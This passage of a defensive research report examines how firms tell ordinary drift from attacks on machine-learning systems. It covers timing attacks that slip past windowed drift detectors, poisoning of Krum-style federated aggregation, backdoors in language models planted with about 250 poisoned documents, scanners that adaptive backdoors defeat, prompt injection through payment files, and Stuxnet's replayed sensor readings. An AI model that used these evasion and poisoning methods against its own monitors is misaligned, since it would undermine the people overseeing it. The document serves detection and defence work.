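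An attacker may prefer not to set off any alarm. Most drift detectors compare data from two windows of time, and Hinder and colleagues work out exactly which changes this comparison misses. Suppose the data are a mixture of two distributions, P and Q, and a share f(t) comes from P at time t. Consider a detector that compares the latest l days with the l days before them. Even with unlimited data, it misses the drift if and only if

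f(t) = f(t + l) for all t,

because both windows then always contain P and Q in the same overall proportions. If the bank compares each week with the previous one, a gang that attacks every Monday at the same volume will cause no difference between the windows after its first two weeks.

Other windows miss different changes. If the detector compares the latest l days with a fixed reference period, it misses a change that repeats every l days and has the same average as the reference period. If the reference period grows to include all past data, the detector misses a change only if it occurs within the initial reference period and the mixture afterwards stays at that period's average.

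Hinder and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial streams of 1,000 records, with 500 runs for each combination of stream and detector. They recorded the smallest p-value in each run (the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing has changed). When a detector compared two adjacent windows of 100 records on a repeating stream, the smallest p-value was between 0.27 and 0.39 in the middle 80% of runs, far too high to raise an alarm. On the same stream, it was practically zero for a detector with a fixed reference window of 150 records.

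A firm can therefore protect itself by combining detectors with different windows, since a change goes unnoticed only if all of them miss it. Detectors that search for any change within a single window do not have this weakness. The attack also requires close control over timing, and Hinder and colleagues acknowledge that it may be numerically unstable.

The same theory can help a firm ignore changes it expects. In pressure data from a water network with a leak, a detector with one-day windows flagged weekends, while one with one-week windows mainly flagged the leak. A bank could choose windows that ignore weekly shopping patterns, but its detector would then also miss a thief who kept to those patterns.

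### Separating drifting records from poisoned ones

One defence against poisoning is to discard unusual records before training. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) tested this on spam and handwritten digits. Adding poison equal to 20% of the training set raised a spam classifier's error rate from 11.2% to 19.5%, and a digit classifier's from 3.7% to 39.1%. A filter that discarded records too far from a small trusted set brought the spam error back down to 11.4%.

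The filter worked because this attack was designed to maximise damage without concealment, which produced extreme records. Simply flipping labels did less damage to an undefended model, but Paudice and colleagues found it much harder to detect. When the world is changing, such a filter may also remove the data that the model most needs, because records from a new pattern are also far from the old trusted ones.

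Malware detection is a good place to study this problem because the ordinary changes are large. *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Drift in ML-Based Android Malware Detection* (2025) cites a classifier whose F1 score, which combines missed malware and false alarms into one number, fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months of deployment. Most evaluations in this field would not show such a fall because, as *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) notes, they implicitly assume that the training and test samples come from the same period.

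In 2024, Yudin, Reddy and colleagues compared drifting and poisoned samples in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*. One detector they examined, CADE, compresses each sample into a short list of numbers, placing samples from the same malware family close together, and flags any sample that is far from every family. On Android apps, drifting and poisoned samples were both scattered throughout this compressed space, so a detector based on distance could not tell them apart. It also had trouble recognising drift, because many small families formed no clear clusters.

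Yudin and colleagues propose a different test, which adds noise to a sample and measures how much the model's raw score changes. If the sample contains a backdoor trigger, the noise should damage it and change the score substantially. They tried this on network traffic with models that already contained a backdoor, and withheld one application's traffic from training to represent drift. In one experiment, they replaced 100 of each sample's 784 input values with values from malware. The score changed by about 225% on average for poisoned samples, 150% for the withheld Gmail traffic and 25% to 75% for familiar traffic.

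This is the most encouraging of the malware results, because the test generates new evidence about a sample, which can lower the theoretical limit on a monitor's errors. But the margin is narrow, since the best cut-off for detecting poison was a change of 140% to 160%, about where the average Gmail sample lay. When traffic from the Tinba botnet represented drift, the poisoned samples still stood out, but the drifting samples looked like familiar traffic.

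An earlier poison detector, DUBIOUS, did much worse. It caught 96% of poisoned samples but misclassified 32% of all samples, mostly because it flagged benign traffic. If the test contained equal numbers of poisoned and benign samples, DUBIOUS flagged about 60% of the benign ones. At that rate, a flag would raise a sample's chance of being poisoned from 2% to only about 3%. The error rate on the withheld Gmail traffic was 72%.

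In these experiments, "drift" means only samples of a type that was missing from the training data. Some of the drifting samples are the work of criminals, because Tinba is malicious software. The noise test separates samples with a planted trigger from samples without one, but it does not show whether anybody caused the change deliberately. If a gang used a new fraud technique without a trigger, it would count as drift.

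### Attackers who know about the drift detector

*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) considers attackers who must get past a classifier and a drift detector at once. Staff inspect the 500 samples that the detector ranks as most unusual, out of 6,212 in one dataset and 4,103 in another. An attack succeeds if the classifier labels a malicious file as harmless and the file stays out of those 500. The attacker knows 10% of the training data, trains substitute models on it, and applies the same modification to every malicious file. In Bodmas, a dataset of Windows programs, the attacker can change only 17 of 2,381 features without breaking the file.

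Larger modifications succeeded more often against the Bodmas classifier alone. For modifications designed with a substitute classifier, the success rate rose from about 78% to nearly 100% as the permitted change grew from a quarter of each feature's range to the whole range. When CADE was also in place, larger modifications could reduce success because they made the files unlike anything in the training data. They were less of a disadvantage against Transcendent, another drift detector, which measures a sample's distance from the boundary between malicious and harmless files. A strange file can look typical by that measure if it lies far on the harmless side.

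Yang and colleagues found that adding more poisoned files could also make an attack easier for CADE to detect. They added a trigger to harmless files, left the labels correct, and assumed that the victim would retrain on these files. Against the classifier alone, 100 such files in Bodmas were enough for a success rate of up to 100%. But CADE's network has to reconstruct its training samples, and a small network has limited capacity to represent many different poisoned files as typical harmless ones. In one comparison, increasing the number of poisoned files from 100 to 1,000 raised the average anomaly score of malicious files with the trigger from 504 to 1,016. With a larger network, the score barely changed.

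Drift detectors therefore seem to hinder heavy-handed attackers more than restrained ones. This design also leaves the diagnosis to the people who inspect the 500 files and assumes they recognise every malicious one. Bank staff inspecting 500 unusual payments would have a harder job, because labels for payments arrive late.

### Honest and malicious participants in federated learning

In federated learning, several parties train one model without sharing their data. Each party trains the model on its own records and sends the resulting change, called an update, to a server that combines the updates. If a group of banks trains a fraud model this way, a bank with unusual customers will send an unusual update, and so may a bank under an attacker's control. The server cannot inspect either bank's data to find out why its update is unusual. A drift monitor has much the same problem, except that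 it compares months instead of participants.

Many defences assume that honest updates are similar to one another. Krum, one of the best known, selects the update closest to its neighbours. *SpectralKrum* (2025) warns that when honest participants' data differ, Krum can treat a centrally placed attack as the honest consensus. Suppose five city banks send the update (1, 0), five rural banks send (−1, 0), and the attacker sends (0, 0.8), which moves the model in a direction that no honest bank's data support. With eleven participants and Krum set to tolerate one attacker, it adds up each update's squared distances to its eight nearest neighbours and picks the lowest total. Each honest update scores 13.6 and the attacker's scores 13.1, so the server adopts the attacker's update. If all ten honest banks had sent (1, 0), each of their updates would have scored zero and Krum would have chosen one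 of them.

*GuardFed* (2025) similarly argues that natural differences between honest participants hide small malicious changes from defences that compare the direction of updates. But *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning, warns that removing outliers can exclude honest participants when their data are very different. It recommends filtering more cautiously in such cases and, where the differences are strong, adding a trusted signal such as validation data held by the server.

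Several recent designs try to learn how benign updates vary. *GShield* (2025) groups updates by direction, fits a statistical profile to the benign ones, and filters out updates that do not match it. It needs no separate clean dataset or prior knowledge of the attacker. But the profile depends on the updates used to build it, so an attacker who takes part from the start might influence what counts as normal.

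*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) instead tracks each participant's loss over time and reduces the influence of anyone whose loss stagnates or jumps. Participants stay in the system and can regain trust by behaving steadily. This seems fairer to a bank with unusual customers, because its loss may start high but should fall steadily as the model learns. However, the experiment used only images of handwritten digits and attackers who manipulated the loss, which is what the method monitors. A sudden change in an honest bank's customers would also make its loss jump.

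*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) argues that anomaly-based defences cannot distinguish hostile updates from natural variation. In its tests, Krum and a related defence did not make targeted attacks less successful even when participants had similar data, and they did worse when the data differed. The paper's alternative, Sentinel, uses remote attestation, where each participant's device provides evidence of the software it ran, regardless of how unusual its data are. But correct software can still train on false records, so attestation would probably not expose a gang that poisons an honest bank's data through ordinary customer accounts.

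### How far the results carry over to language models

Most of these experiments use small classifiers with a fixed set of answers. They usually rely on labels and test an attack the researchers chose in advance. When a language model writes free text, there is often no single correct answer, so an error-rate alarm has no definite errors to count. The hypothetical bank's language model is an easier case because it either releases or holds each stopped payment. The bank can later count how many released payments were fraudulent, though with the same delays and false labels as before.

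Monitors can also check text inputs. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends converting inputs into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and comparing them with a trusted baseline. It also suggests tracking how often users make each type of request, because a sudden spike "without an operational explanation" may indicate that an attacker is steering the system. Diagnosing a spike therefore depends mostly on people who can supply that explanation because they know, for instance, that the company launched a product that week.

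Prompt injection is hard to find this way because a few inputs can cause harm. Suppose the model reads 10,000 payment files a month, and 100 of them normally mention a compliance check. If an attacker's instructions raise that number to 144, the share goes from 1% to 1.44% and the PSI is about 0.002, far below any usual threshold. *DriftGuard* suggests a partial remedy, monitoring high-risk parts of the data separately as well as the data as a whole. Among the files that mention a compliance check, the 44 extra files are a 44% increase. The bank would notice that, although the cause could still be a payment app that had started adding a standard compliance note.

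The noise test from the malware experiments is also hard to apply to text. Replacing words in a sentence can change its meaning, so a large change in the model's answer would not necessarily point to a hidden trigger. Input monitors would also not detect that a supplier had replaced the model.

The work on adversarial drift is most relevant where a language model keeps learning after deployment. A bank that rents a model usually does not retrain it on each month's files, so a false drift alarm would not automatically corrupt it. But some systems update from user feedback, and *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* describes how an attacker could gradually change the model's behaviour by poisoning that feedback. The bank's staff might give the same kind of feedback in good faith if their standards for releasing payments had changed.

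## Experiments with checks on the model, its training data and its supplier

Monitoring data and errors can reveal a change without showing whether it is in the payments or the model. A swap test separates the two. The hypothetical bank runs the March and May versions of its scoring system, each with its own threshold, on both months' payments. Suppose each version misses 5% of the fraud in the March payments and 9% in the May payments. The rise then comes from a change in the payments, not from the retraining between the two versions, and the new model is as accurate overall as the old one on either month's data.

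Other causes would give other results. The table shows what to expect if each cause acted alone.

| Cause | March model, March payments | March model, May payments | May model, March payments | May model, May payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, or evasion that fools both versions | 5% | 9% | 5% | 9% |
| Threshold raised in April | 5% | 5% | 9% | 9% |
| Backdoor planted in April and used in May | 5% | 5% | 5% | 9% |
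| Backdoor planted before March, first used in May | 5% | 9% | 5% | 9% |

The bank's result is therefore consistent with both drift and evasion, because in either case the May payments contain frauds that both versions miss. If a gang had tuned its payments to quirks of the May version alone, the March version might catch them, and the figures would look as they would if someone had planted a backdoor in April. But versions trained two months apart probably share most of their weaknesses.

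An old backdoor also gives the same figures as drift, because both versions contain it. If nobody has used the trigger yet, all four figures stay at 5%. Like an error-rate alarm, the test misses frauds that nobody reports.

The bank can run a swap test only if it kept the old model, its settings and the old data. *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends keeping versions of both models and training data, and comparing each new model with its predecessor on the same test data before release. It also advises looking for declines in specific areas, since an average can hide them. For the rented language model, the bank needs the supplier to keep the March version available.

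### Hashes, signatures and change records

A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file. Changing a single weight in a model gives a completely different hash, and with a modern hash function nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. If the bank stored hashes of its weights, prompts and settings in March, it can check in May whether any of those files changed, even if the change is too small to affect a performance test. Signing the hash with a secret key also shows whose key approved the file.

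The bank retrains its model every month, so the weights are expected to change. Comparing the model in service with the one that staff approved is therefore the useful check. A mismatch is strong evidence of an unapproved change, though an intruder, the overnight agent or a rushed engineer could have made it. Provenance records, which AWS recommends for training data, would help narrow down the source of the change.

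A match is weaker evidence. A gang that poisons the training data through its own customer accounts never touches the model file, and the bank itself trains and signs the poisoned model. A supplier can validly sign a model that contains a backdoor. An intruder with a stolen login may also have permission to approve changes.

Customers cannot hash a hosted model because they cannot download it. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out that the model name in a hosted service is a claim without cryptographic evidence. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, discuss trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of hardware that can prove what software they ran. Suppliers would have to adopt them. A supplier could instead send a mathematical proof that a particular model produced each answer. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking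 of LLM APIs*, note that one such system takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is too slow for most uses.

### Running a reference set

The bank can do part of the swap test every night, without waiting for customers to complain, by running the system on a reference set of fixed inputs with known correct answers. If results on the reference set get worse, the model or the software around it has changed. If they stay the same while live results get worse, the cause is more likely to be in the live inputs.

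The scoring model should give the same payment the same score every time, apart from tiny rounding differences, so one clearly different score is enough to show a change. For the language model, the bank has to compare rates over many runs.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to hosted models. The system regularly samples answers to a fixed set of prompts and measures how far the distribution of answers has moved. It then shuffles the old and new answers to see how large a distance chance alone would produce, and accumulates the evidence over successive rounds. In controlled trials, it detected changes to the model's version, its numerical precision and the software running it, all of which can happen while uptime and response speed look normal.

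Testing a model frequently with scored questions can be expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues estimate that asking 100 algebra questions every hour would cost $332 a year at one OpenAI model's prices. They also mention a project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. These costs matter to volunteers who monitor many models, but they are hardly significant for a bank that monitors one.

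A more serious limitation is that a reference set covers only the cases somebody put in it, so it will not contain next month's fraud technique or an attacker's secret trigger. A dishonest supplier could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model, an evasion that Cai and colleagues describe. The bank should therefore keep the set secret and mix its prompts with ordinary traffic.

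If the results do change, the bank should ask the supplier whether it changed any part of the service, rather than whether it replaced the model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) considers models whose configuration changes while their dated version name stays the same. The supplier regards such a model as the same one throughout, so it could truthfully answer that it had not replaced it.

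### Testing whether a supplier still serves the same model

A customer can also test for a change without knowing any correct answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample problem. The customer collects answers to the same prompts from today's service and from a trusted source, which can be a copy of the published model or the same service at an earlier date. The test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy,

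MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)],

where p and p′ are answers from the trusted source, q and q′ are answers from the service, E is an average and k measures how similar two answers are. The most effective k in their experiments counts the positions at which two answers have the same token, meaning a word or part of a word.

Suppose each answer is a single word, and the language model used to release a certain payment 30% of the time but now releases it 50% of the time. Two old answers agree with probability 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. Two new answers agree with probability 0.5, as do an old one and a new one. The MMD is 0.58 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.08. It would be zero if the model had not changed.

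In simulations with about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4%. The changes included watermarking and quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save money. The test was much less likely to detect 16-bit weights, a milder reduction in precision.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services selling four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the published models. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the suppliers that passed, but according to the paper, the company learned of the research only on publication.) A detected difference does not necessarily mean worse results. On a coding benchmark, the measured distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed.

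Cai and colleagues had less success with tests based on text alone. For smaller models, the power of the MMD test against quantisation stayed below 20%. Classifiers trained to tell a quantised model's text from the original's were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model for its name doesn't help much either, because a hidden instruction from the supplier can often make it name another model.

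Later methods are cheaper and more sensitive. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and some suppliers return the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the single letter "x", request one token of output and compare the average log probabilities over time. This method can detect a single step of extra training, and hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year. However, only 23% of the services they could reach return log probabilities.

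*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that achieves comparable performance using only text. It looks for prompts on which two tokens almost tie for first place. The odds between two tokens are exp((z₁ − z₂)/T), where z₁ and z₂ are the model's scores for them and T is the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. If a tiny change in the model turns an exact tie into a gap of 0.01, even odds become 1.01 to 1 at a temperature of 1, which is practically undetectable. At a temperature of 0.001, they become about 22,000 to 1, so one of the two answers practically disappears. To find suitable prompts, the method sends short random ones three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeps any that produce different answers. This worked for 78% of 131 services.

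Both groups also monitored commercial services, which gives a rough idea of how common silent changes are. Log-probability tracking found 37 suspected changes across 189 services, or 0.86 per service per year. The near-tie method found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services within 23 days, or about 2.4 per service per year. A supplier's public changelog confirmed one of the eight, a switch to an entirely different model. At these rates, a service has a 13% to 33% chance of changing at least once in any two months.

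The bank could therefore find that its supplier changed the language model between March and May, even though that change had nothing to do with the missed fraud. To check, the bank can count how many of the additional missed frauds reached the language model. If none did because the scoring model let them all through, the supplier's change does not explain them.

None of these tests identifies the cause of a change. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues state that their method cannot distinguish an infrastructure change from a model update, and an intruder's change could look the same. Suppliers may not explain a change either. When the researchers contacted them about suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not share details.

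A sensitive test can also flag an honest supplier. Suppliers choose their own temperatures, repetition penalties and default instructions, often without documenting them, and all of these alter the text. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for this. It measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the claimed model, then fits one temperature to the whole batch to absorb differences in settings. It counts the answers that remain very surprising and compares that number with the highest count that 16 to 19 legitimate configurations would normally produce.

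Across 26 services that ran the model they claimed to run, *API-TAIL* had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9%. With 200 requests, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting that a cheaper model was answering one request in ten, in 13 of 16 comparisons. An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test never detected this in the comparisons that included that test. In one comparison, however, *API-TAIL* never detected an older release of the same model answering one request in ten, and detected it only 7% of the time at one request in four. The auditor also needs a copy of the claimed model, so the method does not work for models whose weights are secret.

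*AgentProv* (2026) notes that many agent services return only a structured action, such as a command to hold a payment, which leaves little text to test. It proposes examining the model's choice of tools instead, because models differ consistently in this. A stricter check could be possible if the supplier cooperates. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes tests of the overall output distribution from checks that use the supplier's random seed, with which a trusted copy of the model should produce nearly the same tokens.

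### Scanning for backdoors

If the bank has a model's weights, it can search them directly for a backdoor. The US intelligence research agency IARPA began a programme on this in 2020, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the investigator has reference models for comparison, but in large models the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input pattern that sets off the hidden behaviour. It needs much more computing power but was probably the programme's most successful approach.

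The programme's most awkward finding for diagnosis is that models often develop "natural" trojans without any attacker. For instance, a model may learn to recognise cows by the grass behind them. If every payment in the bank's training data with "school trip" in the reference was honest, the model might learn to pass any payment with those words. A scanner could find this shortcut and a thief could exploit it, although nobody planted it. Reese and colleagues conclude that such cases make it harder to tell a flawed model from an attacked one. They also regard large language models as an unsolved problem, because there are too many possible text inputs to search.

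Researchers have since made some progress on language models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that needs no advance knowledge of the trigger. It detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen is too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still raise no false alarms on 13 of them about 5% of the time. If the scanner had that error rate and 2% of models had backdoors, only about 8% of the models it flagged would actually contain one.

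The scanner generates text freely from the model and relies on memorised poisoned training data appearing in that text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this premise on a backdoor triggered by obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor. A trigger that is a theme or tone leaves no fixed phrase for the model to repeat.

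Other scanners have failed against attacks outside their assumptions. The trigger in *MetaBackdoor* (2026) is the length of the input, so a thief could activate it by padding a payment file. BAIT, a scanner that looks for outputs with an unusually strong link to some hidden condition, missed this backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a method that reads part of the trigger phrase from the weights alone. It succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, but on none of 16 built by an attacker who adapted to the method, and the adaptation did not weaken the backdoor. These practical failures of particular scanners are separate from the proof that no efficient test can find certain backdoors.

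### How few poisoned documents are enough

Investigators can search the training data instead of the model, but there may be very little to find. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports what was then the largest experiment of this kind, by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data to which they had added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary document, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

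The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters. The models wrote normally without the trigger, so testing them on a reference set would probably not have revealed the problem.

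In fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, the number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues trained a Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

This makes spot checks of training data nearly useless. If ordinary documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the largest models' training data would contain about 155 million documents, and one in 620,000 would be poisoned. An auditor would have to read about 1.9 million random documents for a 95% chance of finding a poisoned one. An automatic filter that wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean documents would produce about 155,000 false alarms. Random gibberish is easy to filter out, but a real attacker could write something more plausible.

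The experiments do not show that 250 documents would compromise a finished commercial model. Souly and colleagues did not test whether these backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and continued training on clean data slowly weakened another backdoor they studied. They also taught the models only simple behaviours. The figure of 250 does not apply to the bank's fraud model, which is a different kind of system. But if the bank fine-tunes a language model on its own files, a low percentage of suspicious files should not reassure it.

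### Tracing bad outputs to training records

Once the bank has confirmed a bad output, it can search for the training records that caused it rather than for anything suspicious. An early method was *Poison Forensics* by Shan and colleagues (2022). *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), a study of malicious suggestions from coding assistants, describes this method as repeatedly sorting the training data into clusters and eliminating some of them until only the files responsible for the malicious behaviour remain.

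Language models need different techniques. Many existing methods measure how strongly each training example and the bad output would push the model's weights in the same direction. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) instead compares their effects on the model's internal representations. In its experiment, 5% of the 5,000 fine-tuning examples contained a trigger and a response with altered sentiment. Given a bad output, the new method found the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. The weight-based methods did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were very similar. However, the proportion of poisoned data was about 30,000 times that in the training data of the largest models in the previous experiment, so the result does not show that tracing works across a web-sized training set.

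Many language models also look up documents while answering, and an attacker can poison those documents without interfering with the model's training. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses a second language model to identify the texts responsible for a reported wrong answer. In tests on three datasets, this method was more than 97.4% accurate, with fewer than 2.7% false positives and 3.2% false negatives. This method is more practical for the bank, because it holds the documents even if it rents the model. But *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) found that poisoned material can also lead a model to give an answer that matches no single injected text, particularly when the retrieved documents are varied or noisy, which leaves no clear text to trace.

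Finding influential records does not prove that somebody planted them. Suppose the frauds missed in May trace back to 300 payments that staff labelled honest in April. If a few accounts opened in the same week made all 300 payments, poisoning is more likely. If the payments came from unrelated customers who were slow to complain, the labels were probably mistakes. The bank needs account records to tell these cases apart, but it has to delete or relabel the payment records either way.

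### Explanations and internal activity

Explanations of individual decisions can expose ordinary faults. If they show that the age of the payee's account lowered the score of every missed fraud, the bank might check that field and find that a broken data feed has been entering ten years for every payee. Explanations are less useful for detecting intent, because a natural shortcut and a planted one could look the same.

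In *Explaining poisoned AI models*, Bajcsy, Cardone and colleagues (2025) try to compare how clean and poisoned models work. They measure how heavily a model uses its individual units and groups of units, and use this to describe how it encodes its training data. They worked with models from the IARPA programme, where investigators knew which ones contained a backdoor. A bank with one suspicious model might have no clean counterpart to compare it with.

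Investigators can read a language model's internal activity while it processes a prompt. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites an experiment in which simple classifiers trained on this activity ranked cases where a backdoored model was about to misbehave above normal cases more than 99% of the time. Some versions of the classifiers needed no knowledge of the trigger. The backdoors were planted deliberately, so the experiment is weaker evidence about backdoors of unknown design.

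*LoRAScan* (2026) examines activity in adapters, small sets of extra weights that customise a model. It rejected 98.5% of prompts with a trigger and accepted 96.6% of clean ones. If 44 of the bank's 10,000 monthly files contained a trigger, the method would catch about 43 of them but also flag about 340 clean files. Staff might still find this worthwhile, since they would have to check only about 380 files instead of 10,000.

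Recognising a trigger also does not necessarily reveal what causes the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with a harmless backdoor that made them continue English text in French or German. The researchers separated the models' internal activity into features and found some that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. But those features did not always control the change of language, and suppressing features elsewhere in the model could stop it. An investigator who switched off the feature that best identified the trigger might therefore leave the backdoor working.

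The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the reasoning many language models write before they answer is also becoming weaker evidence of what a model did.

### Which checks a firm can run

The checks a firm can run depend largely on its access to the model. In the table below, a customer can only send inputs and read outputs, a deployer also holds the weights and settings, and a developer also has the training data. The bank is the developer of its scoring model but only a customer for its language model, so it can investigate the scoring model far more thoroughly.

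| Check | Customer | Deployer | Developer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference set | Yes | Yes | Yes | New kinds of input and unused triggers |
| Statistical test for a silent change | Yes, though some tests need log probabilities or a copy of the model | Yes | Yes | Who or what caused the change, and whether it did harm |
| Swap test | Only if the supplier keeps the old version available | Yes, with saved versions and labelled data | Yes, with saved versions and labelled data | Drift or evasion, and backdoors in both versions |
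| Hashes and signatures | Only for its own prompts and settings | Yes | Yes | Misused logins and problems present before approval |
| Backdoor scan | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Unfamiliar triggers, and whether anybody planted the one found |
| Reading internal activity | No | Yes | Yes | Whether a suspicious feature causes the behaviour |
| Tracing to source records | Only for documents it supplies | Only for documents and fine-tuning data it holds | Yes | Whether the records are malicious or honest mistakes |

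## Case reports from industrial control systems

Plants and utilities had to tell faults from attacks long before banks ran AI models. In an industrial control system, sensors measure conditions such as pressure or water level, and small dedicated computers called controllers adjust pumps and valves in response. Operators watch the process on screens. Sensors get dirty and cables corrode, so operators regularly see wrong readings and usually blame wear. An attacker who can imitate these failures can therefore make an attack look like wear.

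Chockalingam et al. (2021), in a study of Dutch floodgates, mention a blackout in Ontario and parts of the United States. A software bug had silenced an alarm, so operators did not know they needed to redistribute power. In the next case, attackers deliberately kept operators equally uninformed.

### Sabotage that looked like bad equipment

Stuxnet was malicious software built to damage centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Centrifuges are fast-spinning cylinders that separate heavier uranium from lighter, and the type Iran used was unreliable. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* cites officials who said that failures could reach 10% a year. The plant ran its centrifuges in groups of 164, called cascades. At that rate, a cascade would lose one or two centrifuges in a typical month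 and three or more in about one month in six, so one or two extra failures caused by sabotage would be hard to notice.

Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, reconstructs two versions of the Stuxnet attack from the code. The first raised the gas pressure in the centrifuges. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop to operators and automatic alarms. It closed valves so that gas could enter but not leave, and miscalibrated the pressure sensors so that the relief valves stayed shut. It also monitored the centrifuges so that it could stop before they failed all at once. Langner infers that the attackers wanted the rotors to wear out early, since the sudden loss of hundreds would have led engineers to the cause.

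The second version, from 2009, changed the rotor speeds about once a month. One run raised them from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes. The next slowed them to 120 and brought them back up. Langner found that this version simply suspended the controller's normal program, although many accounts say that it replayed readings like the first. Any screen that took its data from the controller would have kept showing the last speed from before the attack. Rotor speed is normally constant, so a frozen number looked right. Staff could have heard the change if they had taken off their ear protection.

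Little is known outside Iran about what the plant's engineers concluded. Some major problem hit at least 11 cascades between November 2009 and late January 2010. A member of Iran's computer emergency team told Langner that the team ran no tests of its own in 2010 and followed his group's findings instead.

The correction came from outside the plant and took about three years. Somebody uploaded the first version of the malware to a shared virus-scanning site in 2007, but no anti-virus company understood what it was. In 2010 VirusBlokAda, a little-known Belarusian company, found the second version, which spread between Windows computers by conspicuous methods. Analysis of the code then showed what the attackers were trying to do, but not which centrifuges they broke. Langner accepts that the problems in inspectors' 2009 reports could have had another cause.

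### A burnt-out pump in Illinois

In November 2011 a pump failed at the Curran-Gardner water district near Springfield, Illinois. Staff had noticed glitches in the remote-access system for two or three months. On 8 November a repairman found a June login from a Russian internet address in the control system's logs, listed beside the username of Jim Mimlitz, whose company had helped set up the system. The information reached a state intelligence centre, which reported two days later that an intruder from Russia had switched the system on and off until the pump burned out.

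*Comedy of Errors Led to False ‘Water-Pump Hack’ Report* (Zetter, 2011) traces the suspected hack to a legitimate login. Mimlitz was on holiday in Russia when the district phoned and asked him to look at some data, so he logged in from there. Nobody at the intelligence centre had called him to check. He attributed the glitches to changes that another contractor had made about a year earlier.

The correction came 13 days after the centre's report. ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems, sent people to interview staff, inspect the equipment and collect logs. Its *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report*, dated 23 November 2011, found no evidence of an intrusion, although analysis of the pump failure was continuing. Mimlitz told Zetter that the logs pointed to an electrical or mechanical failure. The district was fortunate to have those logs, because control systems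 often lack good logging, according to a senior official quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Illinois utility targeted by cybersaboteurs?*

Apart from not making a phone call, the investigators' main mistake was to give too much weight to a login from five months before the failure. The further back investigators search, the more likely they are to find a harmless login that looks suspicious. If such logins occur in one month in ten, a search of five months will find at least one 41% of the time, compared with 10% for a search of only the month of the failure. If an attack leaves a suspicious login in the final month 80% of the time, finding one in that month is eight times as likely under an attack as under a fault, but finding one anywhere in the five months is only about twice as likely.

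### A disputed intrusion in Florida

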